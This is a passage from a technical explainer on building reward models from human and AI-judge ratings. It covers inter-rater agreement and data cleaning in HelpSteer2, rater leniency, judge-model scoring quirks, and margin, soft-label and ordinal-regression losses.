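Here $D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same answer, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared difference between scores paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, scores of 0 and 4 add 16 times as much disagreement as scores of 0 and 1.

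Kappa also depends on how much the answers vary. The final helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, compared with only 0.65 for coherence, because nearly all answers were coherent. The average squared difference between randomly paired scores is twice the variance, or about 3.2 for helpfulness and 0.84 for coherence. If raters differed by an average squared distance of 0.5 on both qualities, kappa would be 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.41 for coherence. The reported final values are 0.791 and 0.428, so the low figure for coherence doesn't mean raters found it harder to judge.

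Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project. Some of that was real improvement, since the team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. But the team also kept only the three closest ratings of each answer and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. Dropping answers whose remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 raised kappa to 0.791. In total, NVIDIA and its contractor excluded about half of the ratings.

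### Cleaning the comparisons

Three to five raters also compared each pair. The dataset stores their labels as −3, −2 and −1 when the first answer is much better, better or slightly better, and as 3, 2 and 1 when the second answer is much better, better or slightly better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three closest ratings, discarded the pair if these differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their mean to a whole number. They then dropped every pair whose rounded mean was 0.

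| Ratings | Closest three | Span | Mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | not used | discarded |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | second answer better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33 | rounds to 0, dropped |
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1.67 | second answer better |

The first row is the paper's own example of a pair that fails the test. Dropping the −3 leaves the three closest ratings, which still span four points.

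The scale has no 0, so three ratings that span at most two points can include both signs only if they are all −1s and 1s. Their mean is then −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to 0. In every remaining pair, the kept ratings therefore agree on which answer is better. A discarded rating may disagree strongly, like the −3 in the last row.

About 10% of pairs failed the span test, and 22% of the samples had an overall preference of 0. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings, 0.843 after the first round of filtering, and 0.878 without the samples whose overall preference was 0.

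Removing disagreement raises agreement by construction, yet the paper treats the final figure as a sign of reliable data. Suppose three raters ignore the answers and each toss a coin to decide which one to call slightly better. Their kappa is about 0. All three tosses match for a quarter of the pairs, and the cleaning rule drops the rest, so kappa for the remaining pairs is 1 even though the labels are still worthless. The raw figure of 0.489 is a better guide to how well a new rater would agree with the existing ones. A developer would need fresh ratings, or a test of models trained with and without cleaning, to find out whether it improved the labels.

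Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also point out that 0.878 is higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness scores. But the helpfulness scores had no step to remove near-ties, so 0.843 is the fairer figure to set against 0.791. This reduces the advantage of comparisons to about 0.05. The raw figures are closer, at 0.489 for comparisons and 0.465 for scores.

Dropping the zeros has a cost too, since a reward model then learns nothing from the pairs that divided the raters.

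### Preferences between equally scored answers

When both answers had the same helpfulness score, raters showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. This suggests that people can often choose between answers with the same score, such as B and C.

The 45.5% figure probably overstates how often this happens. Three raters tossing coins would all choose the same answer 25% of the time. With four raters, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always would. Keeping only the closest three ratings would therefore produce a consistent preference for every pair that five raters judged by coin toss. The instruction to choose the shorter of two equal answers could also make raters agree when they see no difference in quality. A breakdown by number of raters and by answer length would show how much of the 45.5% remains after accounting for these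 effects.

For pairs with unequal scores, the two kinds of label mostly agreed. The correlation between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90. Slight preferences most often went with a difference of one point (58.0%), while 93.4% of the strongest went with a difference of three or four. However, the raters compared the answers just after scoring them, so they may have been trying to stay consistent. Having separate groups of raters give the scores and the preferences would be a stricter test.

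Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They may have been favoring whichever answer they read last. But the second answer also had the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% to 33.9%), so it may have come from a stronger model more often. Showing each pair in both orders, to different raters, would distinguish between these explanations.

### Strict and lenient raters

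Raters differ in leniency, meaning how high their scores are on average, and in spread, meaning how much of the scale they use. If each answer gets only one or two ratings, its score depends partly on who happened to read it. The usual correction standardizes each rater's scores:

$$z = \frac{s - m_r}{d_r},$$

where $s$ is the score, $m_r$ is the rater's mean score, and $d_r$ is the standard deviation of that rater's scores. In the table, raters 1 and 2 scored the same three answers. Raters 3 and 4 apply the scale in exactly the same way as each other, but rater 4 received worse answers.

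| Rater | Answers seen | Scores | Standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | same as rater 2 | 1, 3, 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 2 | same as rater 1 | 3, 4, 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 3 | good answers | 3, 4, 5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 4 | poor answers | 1, 2, 3 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Standardizing works for the first two raters. Rater 2 is more lenient and uses less of the scale, but after standardizing, the two agree about every answer. For the other two raters, standardizing turns correct scores into wrong ones. Rater 3's worst answer and rater 4's best answer both deserve a 3, but they end up at −1.22 and 1.22. A reward model trained on these numbers would learn that rater 4's answer is much better than rater 3's.

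The developer can't tell from the scores alone which case applies, because raters 2 and 3 gave identical scores. The simplest protection is to assign answers to raters at random, so that everyone gets a similar mix. Each rater then needs to score a reasonable number of answers. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, as helpfulness scores do in HelpSteer2, the mean of ten scores has a standard error of 0.4. If random assignment isn't possible, the developer can give every rater the same small set of answers and estimate each rater's leniency and spread from that set alone.

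Graded comparisons avoid part of this problem because a lenient rater thinks better of both answers, so the leniency cancels. Raters can still differ in how readily they choose "much better". Dividing each rater's scores by their typical size for that rater would correct for this, again provided that raters see similar pairs.

### An early test in translation

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested the common assumption that comparing answers is easier and more reliable than scoring them. They used 800 machine translations of TED talks from German into English. Sixteen students scored single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen chose between two translations or marked "no preference". Some items appeared twice to measure each rater's consistency. Agreement between raters was measured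 with Krippendorff's alpha, which also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and can handle any number of raters.

| Measure (alpha) | Five-point scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of each rater with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, scores standardized | 0.28 | no equivalent |
| Between raters, inconsistent raters removed | 0.51 | 0.39 |

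Before any processing, raters agreed with each other equally well in both formats. Individual raters were more consistent when choosing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Standardizing each rater's scores produced a significant improvement. The students found choosing slightly easier, rating it 5.7 against 4.8 for scoring, on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a later summary of this work, gives only the last row of the table and concludes that scores are more reliable. That row compares eight of the sixteen scorers, with standardized scores, against five of the fourteen choosers. Kreutzer and colleagues picked the two cutoffs separately, so the row can't support that conclusion as a general claim.

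The researchers also trained a reward model on each kind of label. The one trained on scores matched an automatic measure of translation quality better, with a correlation of 0.22 in the right direction, against 0.13 for choices. A translation system trained with it reached 28.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 27.8 for choices and 27.0 before this training. Both reward models were weak and were trained on very little human data, and the systems were far simpler than current language models. The study's historical value is mainly as a warning against assuming that comparisons are always more reliable than scores.

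### Measuring strength without fixed levels

With a slider, the developer doesn't have to choose a number of steps, but each rater still has to decide what halfway means, and one person's 0.5 may be another's 0.9. Asking raters how much they would pay for an improvement avoids that problem but requires more thought from them. Developers can also infer the strength of a preference from data the labeling process already records, such as how quickly a rater chose or how many raters agreed.

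*ResponseRank* trains a reward model on such signals without assuming they mean the same thing everywhere. A choice made in two seconds may be quick for one person and slow for another, so the method sorts comparisons into groups, for instance by rater, and uses the signal only to order the comparisons within each group. It ranks the fastest choice first, assuming that people decide quickly when the difference between the answers is large.

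The model's strength for a comparison, $s$, is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the other. At the end of every group comes an artificial entry with a strength of 0, which pushes the model to give each chosen answer the higher reward. The model then learns to make the observed order probable. For a group of two comparisons, that probability is

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

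The first fraction is the chance that comparison 1 comes first, and the second is the chance that comparison 2 comes before the artificial entry. Strengths of 1.7 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.42, while swapping them gives 0.17, so training favors a larger reward difference for the quicker choice. A group with one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, so a dataset can mix pairs that have a strength signal with pairs that don't.

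In simulations with artificial response times, *ResponseRank* matched a Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. The test on real labels used MultiPref, where four people compared each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. When the method used agreement among the four as its signal, its accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 was 3.0 percentage points higher than Bradley-Terry's, and it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley-Terry. Using the raters' own statements of strength gave a gain of 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time worked poorly, possibly because MultiPref's raters also had to write justifications and fill in other labels, which made the recorded times hard to interpret.

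These results favor agreement over stated strength, but measuring agreement requires paying for several labels on each pair. Agreement, like choice frequency, can also be high when little is at stake. Stated strength may have done poorly partly because MultiPref's scale has only two levels, "slight" and "clear". The method can rank two comparisons only if their labels differ, and with two levels they often don't.

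### Judge models as scorers

A judge model is cheaper than a person and can score every candidate answer, but its scores tend to cluster on a few values. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs with a known better answer, using a 1-to-5 scale. Llama 70B gave the better answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised this to 92.6%, so most of its failures were ties (42.5% of pairs) rather than reversed rankings (7.4%). A smaller model, InternLM2.5 20B, tied 69% of the pairs.

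The amount of clustering depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the GPT-OSS judges used a broad range of a 1-to-10 scale when scoring solutions to research-level mathematics problems, while the largest Qwen3 judge gave most solutions scores near 10. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also finds that judges compress the scale when they grade essays, so a large difference in quality produces a smaller difference in score. Before labeling a whole dataset, a developer should plot the scores from a few hundred answers and check that the judge uses enough of the scale.

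A developer can often get a finer score from the same judge. The judge assigns a probability to each possible score before it outputs one, and a developer with access to those probabilities can average the scores, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives answer B a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives C 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.2 and 3.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends this average because the most likely score discards the judge's uncertainty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that continuous scores of this kind predicted preferences better than discrete ones, and that taking the most likely score produced the most ties and the lowest accuracy. If the probabilities aren't available, a developer can run the judge many times and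 average its scores.

The choice of scale can also change the result. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numeric scales with the same criteria, then converted the scores to a 0-to-100 range. Compared with the 0-to-5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0-to-5 scale can account for a shift of at most 10 points. More scores moved by over 10 points on tasks that call for judgment (19.9%) than on tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%). Unusual endpoints could have a much larger effect. A scale from 6 to 7 moved 16.0% of scores by more than 10 points, while one from 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5%. Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale, but it is still safest to use an ordinary scale and never combine scores from different scales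 in one dataset.

Asking the judge to choose between two answers avoids tied scores, but the judge may choose differently when asked again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. The instability was concentrated in a few tasks, since the median rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Eleven verdicts were needed for the majority to match the 50-verdict result 95% of the time. The two judges agreed on 76% of tasks.

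The same judges scored the answers separately on a 1-to-10 scale, and scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that judges often pick a winner without much evidence of a difference. Another possibility is that the scores, which averaged above 9, were too close to the top of the scale to show differences the judges could detect. The many stable verdicts fit this explanation. Because the answers were chosen to be close in quality, verdicts on ordinary pairs should be steadier.

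A verdict can be stable and still depend on the order of the answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred response A in 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes this to a bias towards the first answer, but the study also describes the order as random across trials. If A referred to the same response in every trial, a real preference for that response could explain the count. A developer can test for order bias by running each pair in both orders, and can treat a verdict that changes as a tie.

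Absolute scores seem less affected than pairwise preferences by features that appeal to the judge without making an answer better. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added such distractors to answers and found that pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. This may be partly because the scores are coarse, so a small change in the judge's assessment often isn't enough to move an answer to the next level. The difference matters most when the judge's labels are used for training, because the policy can learn to produce whatever features the judge rewards.

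## Fitting a reward model to the labels

A developer has to choose a loss, the formula that measures how badly the reward model's outputs fit the labels. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss.

### Regression on scores

The usual choice for scores is regression with squared error. If $r(x,y)$ is the model's output for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $s$ is the raters' score, the loss is

$$L = (r(x,y) - s)^2.$$

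If the model outputs 3 for answer D, which scored 1, the loss is 4. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues built a regression model by adding one linear layer to Llama 3.1 70B. The layer takes the model's internal state at the end of the answer as input and outputs five numbers, one for each quality the raters scored. A version that predicted only helpfulness was slightly more accurate on RewardBench (93.0% against 92.4%), and it needs no rule for combining five predictions into one reward.

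The reward model outputs a value on the raters' scale. It is trained to minimize squared error, which is smallest at the mean, so an output of 3.6 estimates the average score that raters would give to similar answers. Outputs are therefore comparable across prompts, and a developer can apply one fixed cutoff even to answers that nobody has scored.

A single Bradley-Terry reward means little on its own, because the zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. The best Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7 to the answers in RewardBench. A reward of −5 from that model is informative mainly when compared with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

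However, a regression model must also learn that answers to difficult questions tend to score lower, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question. Squared error also treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal and pulls the rewards of tied answers, such as B and C, together. Even so, when Wang and colleagues trained regression and Bradley-Terry models on the same answers, the two were about equally accurate.

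### Margins, weights and soft labels

For a graded comparison, let $d$ be the current reward gap, meaning the reward of the answer the rater preferred minus the reward of the other. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Developers have adapted it to preference strength in three ways:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(d)$$

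$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

The margin loss comes from Llama 2 (2023). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, with $m$ equal to 3, 2 or 1 for their three levels. It has much the same effect as including every "much better" pair in the dataset three times. They wanted to use the strength of each preference without assuming that the two rewards should differ by at least $m$, which is how they interpreted the margin loss. In their tests, the 70B Llama model scored 92.7% on RewardBench when trained with the scaled loss, and 91.5% with either the plain or the margin loss.

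The soft-label loss treats the strength of a preference as a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this loss to the team behind Apple's language models and give example probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels of strength, from strongest to weakest.

In all three, the developer picks the numbers by hand and has to pick them again if the scale changes from three levels to four.

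### How hard each loss pushes

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a training example pushes the two rewards apart. This push is $1-\sigma(d)$ for the plain loss, $1-\sigma(d-m)$ for the margin loss, $m(1-\sigma(d))$ for the scaled loss and $p-\sigma(d)$ for the soft label. The table shows the push on a "much better" pair at four reward gaps. Its last column is for squared error on the gap, $\tfrac{1}{2}(d-3)^2$, with a target of 3.

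| Current gap | Plain | Margin 3 | Scale 3 | Soft label 0.95 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 | 0.68 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.007 | −0.05 | −3 |

The margin and the scale differ substantially, and the soft label is not a slightly weaker version of the plain loss, although the row for a gap of 1 suggests otherwise.

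The margin and scaled losses push the rewards apart however wide the gap already is. A larger $m$ gives the pair higher priority but doesn't specify how far apart the rewards should end up. In practice, the gap stops growing because the push fades, training ends, or other labels pull the opposite way. Suppose raters judge many similar pairs, and 80% call the first answer much better while 20% call the second slightly better. With enough training, the gap would settle at a value nobody chose, which is 1.4 for the plain loss, 2.5 for the scaled loss and 4.1 for the margin loss.

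The two losses also differ in which pairs they emphasize. The scale triples the gradient for every pair. The margin raises it by only a third when the model has the pair in the wrong order by 1, but by a factor of ten when the pair is correctly ordered by 3, and the factor approaches $e^3$, or about 20, as the gap widens. The margin's extra gradient therefore falls mostly on pairs that the model already orders correctly, while the scale's falls more on pairs where the model disagrees with the label, including those the rater mislabeled.

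A soft label $p$ gives the reward gap $d$ a finite target, because the gradient is zero when $\sigma(d) = p$. For $p = 0.95$ the target is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, and training shrinks any larger gap. The other example values, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, give targets of 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The gradient with respect to the gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude. Squared error on the gap also has a finite target, but its gradient grows without limit as the gap moves away from the target, so a few badly wrong labels can dominate a batch.

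These differences matter mainly for rewards that go on to reinforcement learning.

### Soft labels as a share of the population

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give soft labels a theoretical basis. Their label $Z$ is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that answer 1 is better, and they assume that it matches public opinion on average:

$$E[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

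The right-hand side is the share of the population that prefers answer 1. Suppose it is 70%. Pairwise choices from randomly selected raters satisfy the assumption, because 70% of the labels will be 1 and the rest 0, for an average of 0.7. A format that allows ties, stored as 0.5, also satisfies it if 60% of raters say "equal" and 40% say "better", since the average is again 0.7.

The soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, so with unlimited data only the average label matters, and every format that meets the assumption leads to the same reward model. With limited data, the finer formats have an advantage because their labels scatter less around 0.7. In this example, the variance is 0.21 for pairwise choices and 0.06 with ties allowed. With five levels stored as 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, it can be as low as 0.02. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that Rademacher complexity, a measure of how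 easily a class of models can fit random noise, is never higher with graded labels than with pairwise choices, provided both meet the assumption.

The weak point is the assumption that a score measures the share of people who prefer an answer, because raters normally report how much better they find it. A sensible rater would call a text with a corrected spelling mistake only "slightly better". If that label is stored as 0.75, the reward model is trained as if a quarter of the population preferred the text with the mistake.

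Liu and colleagues propose solving this by telling raters in the guidelines that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Raters would then be estimating how many people prefer an answer, which is a different task and perhaps a harder one. No percentage is obviously right, either. The plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* for ICML 2025 uses 60% as its example, and the experiments use 80%.

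In those experiments, the team used Skywork, a strong reward model with 27 billion parameters, to calculate a preference probability for each pair taken from a public preference dataset. They generated labels with two, three or five levels whose average matched that probability, and trained two small models, a Llama with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma with 2 billion, on those labels. They trained a fourth version on the exact probabilities. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

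| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The label format made little difference on data similar to the training data. On RewardBench, finer labels helped considerably, but most of the gain came from adding a tie option. Going from three levels to five added less than a point for Llama and nothing for Gemma.

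This is close to a best case for graded labels. The team generated the labels without human raters, so that they satisfied the assumption exactly. Finer labels also carried more information from the Skywork model, which was at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. Human labels with five levels would have to overcome rater noise and the confusion between strength and agreement to do as well.

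A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. With 25% ties, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. The RewardBench results showed no clear pattern. Llama scored 76.6% with no ties, 76.7% with 25%, 75.5% with 50% and 77.5% with 75%. Training on only ties failed completely, because the model can then fit the data perfectly by giving every answer the same reward.

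Replacing even half of the decisive pairs with ties did little harm, which may be the more useful finding for a developer. Many pipelines discard ties, leaving fewer pairs to train on and probably losing useful information.

### Learning the thresholds from the data

A developer can fit the number for each level during training instead of choosing it in advance. Statisticians call this ordinal regression, and Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to graded comparisons.

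Take a seven-level scale from −3 to 3, where positive labels favor the first answer, and let $d$ now be the first answer's reward minus the second's. Six thresholds divide the line of possible gaps into seven intervals, one for each label. If a label's interval runs from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

$$P(\text{label} \mid d) = \sigma(b-d) - \sigma(a-d).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the rater's label. For the strongest label in favor of the first answer, $b$ is infinity, and for the strongest label against it, $a$ is minus infinity.

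Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. At a gap of 1, the model assigns a probability of 12% to "much better", 26% to "better", 24% to "slightly better" and 20% to "equal". The remaining 18% goes to the three labels that favor the second answer.

The push is $1 - \sigma(d-a) - \sigma(d-b)$, which is zero when $d$ is halfway between the thresholds $a$ and $b$. "Slightly better" therefore has a target gap of 1, and "better" has one of 2.25. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its push is $1-\sigma(d-3)$, which never reaches zero and is the same as in the margin loss with a margin of 3. Ordinal regression is therefore a margin loss for the strongest labels, except that training sets the margin, while the weaker labels behave more like soft labels, with a finite target gap.

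The simplest version has only three labels: first answer better, equal, and second answer better. This is Rao and Kupper's older model of ties. Liu and colleagues consider it but reject it because it adds a parameter to tune and a five-level version would need several more. Learning the thresholds during training answers most of this objection.

Afsharrad and colleagues also test an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a penalty for each threshold the gap is on the wrong side of, so missing by three levels is penalized more than missing by one. Implementers should check the indices, because the printed formula is off by one threshold for positive labels and gives "equal" and "slightly better" the same interval. If the team's code has the same error, it would have put this loss at a disadvantage in their results.

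The thresholds can be symmetric, so that "much better" and "much worse" begin at the same distance from zero, or training can set all six separately. Symmetry makes sense because the order of the answers should not affect their quality.

### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Rewards and thresholds can grow together. In the example above, a pair labeled "slightly better" with a gap of 1 is in the middle of its interval, and the model gives the label a probability of 24%. Doubling every reward and threshold puts the gap at 2, between thresholds at 1 and 3, and the probability rises to 46%. Multiplying them by ten instead gives 99%.

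Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap in the training data is in its correct interval, scaling up the gaps and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it. Contradictory labels would limit this growth, because misplaced gaps add more to the loss as the scale increases. But a large model trained for eight passes over a small dataset can memorize most of it, and in the team's own run without a penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

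To solve this, they add $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This keeps the thresholds small, and also the rewards, since the two are tied together. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 worked best. At 0.1, the thresholds stayed level for a while and then jumped. The reward model was unreliable during the jumps, so the team excluded checkpoints from those periods. The method improves on choosing several margins by hand, but it still requires tuning one penalty.

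### How ordinal regression performed

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. They tested the models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model detects subtle differences and whether style biases its scores. This gives twelve set-ups for each loss. The table averages the results over the two datasets and three base models.

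| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% |
| Ordinal, symmetric thresholds | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% |

The symmetric ordinal loss was best in seven of the twelve set-ups. On average, it beat the margin loss by 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 3.1 on RewardBench, the scaled loss by a little under 2 points on each, and soft labels by 3.9 and 4.7. The paper describes the advantage as 2 to 5%, which slightly overstates it.

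The other two ordinal losses did worse on average than both the margin and scaled losses. So learning thresholds from the data isn't enough to explain the gain, and only one of the three ordinal losses supports the paper's argument that principled losses beat heuristics.

Each result also comes from a single training run. In the paper's noise experiments, the team randomly moved labels up or down one level before training the symmetric version. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.8% after moving three quarters of them, and 84.6% after moving all of them. Extra noise shouldn't raise accuracy by almost four points, so differences of that size between losses could easily be due to chance.

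The paper attributes this robustness to the learned thresholds. A simpler explanation is that moving a label by one level turns "slightly better" into "better" or "equal" but never reverses the winner, so it would have little effect on benchmark scores that depend only on which answer wins. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones did reduce accuracy, to 80.4%, and replacing half reduced it to 75.7%.

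Afsharrad and colleagues leave the plain Bradley-Terry loss out of their main results and include it in only one comparison, with the symmetric ordinal loss, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The model trained with the plain loss made 433 errors on RewardBench, compared with 282 for the ordinal model. They put more emphasis on the size of those errors. When the plain model preferred the wrong answer, its reward was 3.8 too high on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinal model, and they conclude that the ordinal model makes far less serious mistakes.

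That conclusion doesn't follow, because the penalty on the thresholds shrinks all of the ordinal model's rewards, including the correct ones. Dividing every reward by eight would reduce the average error by the same 87% without changing any decisions. A fair comparison would divide the size of the errors by the typical gap on pairs the model gets right.

### Predicting the strength itself

An ordinal model can also predict the label, which tests whether it has learned anything about preference strength. With Llama on held-out HelpSteer3 data, about 55% of predictions were exactly right and about 85% were within one level. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

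The paper compares the HelpSteer2 figures with those of models trained with the older losses and given thresholds afterwards. The best of these models predicted the exact level 16.1% of the time and came within one level 48.7% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has to learn rewards and thresholds together.

In the full HelpSteer2 comparison data, before ties were removed, about 22% of pairs have a label of 0 and another 33% have a label of −1 or 1. If the test set is similar, a program that always answers "equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The ordinal model beats this baseline by a useful but modest amount. The older losses all do worse than the baseline, which suggests a problem with how the team fitted their thresholds. The team used the training pairs, whose reward gaps the models had already fitted.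 Fitting the thresholds on fresh pairs might have closed part of the difference.

Choosing the label whose interval contains the gap can give a different prediction from choosing the most probable label, although the paper treats the two rules as equivalent. In the example with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a gap of 1 is in the interval for "slightly better", but "better" is more probable because its interval is wider. Anyone reporting exact accuracy should state which rule they used.

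### A distribution over ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines a rating scale with pairwise training. The reward model reads one answer and assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. It needs no added layer, because a language model already gives a probability to each digit as the next piece of text. The chance that the preferred answer wins is the chance that its rating is higher:

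$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_1(i) \sum_{j<i} p_2(j).$$

Suppose the model gives answer B a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives C 30%, 60% and 10%. B then has a 45% chance of getting the higher rating, C has a 13% chance, and the chance of a tie is 42%. If a rater preferred B, the loss is $-\log 0.45$. The loss counts a tie as a failure, so training moves probability towards 9 for preferred answers and towards 1 for the others. The final reward is the probability-weighted average rating, as with judge models. Using the most probable rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points.

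Pairwise choices alone don't determine what a rating of 7 means. The model starts with a meaning learned from ordinary text, but the pairs can't correct it. The paper therefore labels each answer "bad" (ratings 1 to 3), "normal" (4 to 6) or "good" (7 to 9) and trains the model to put its probability in the right range. Rewarding any rating within the range would remove the incentive to separate the two answers further, so the final version, called region flooding, extends the rewarded combinations of ratings until training again favors higher ratings for the winner and lower ones for the loser.

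The models started from Qwen2.5 and trained on 130,000 pairs. Without the coarse labels, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% over four benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.3%. The two models differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence about the loss. Training the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of the new one was a better test, and it lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks.

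The coarse labels changed the benchmark average by less than a point at all four model sizes, lowering it slightly at three. Their benefit was ratings that better matched the quality of the answers. The paper measures calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, using the three quality levels on RewardBench. It was 26.7% for the untrained Qwen model, 10.6% after training on pairs, and 5.2% with the coarse labels. Experts also chose 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. The model trained on pairs generally rated the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5, while the model with coarse labels mostly rated the good ones 7 to 9 and the bad ones 1 to 3.

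An AI model labeled the general data, with simple manual corrections, and the paper attributes the uneven benchmark results to noise in those labels. It reports more consistent gains on role-playing conversations, where people had labeled the answers more carefully. The role-playing test combined four measures, including how often the top-rated answer was good and how often the bottom-rated one was bad. Models trained on a mixture of role-playing and general data averaged 66.3% with the Bradley-Terry loss, 68.1% with the distribution over ratings, and 70.2% with both the distribution and the coarse labels. A fourth model reached 67.9% with what the paper calls Bradley-Terry with a margin, though the formula is a scaled loss because it multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10. This scaling recovered most of the distribution's advantage with a far smaller change to the training code.

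## What reinforcement learning does with the size of a score

A reward model may score answer A one point above B and four points above D. Some training methods use the sizes of those gaps when updating the policy, and others use only the order of the answers.

### The objective and its solution

Lambert derives the policy that exactly maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty:

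$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

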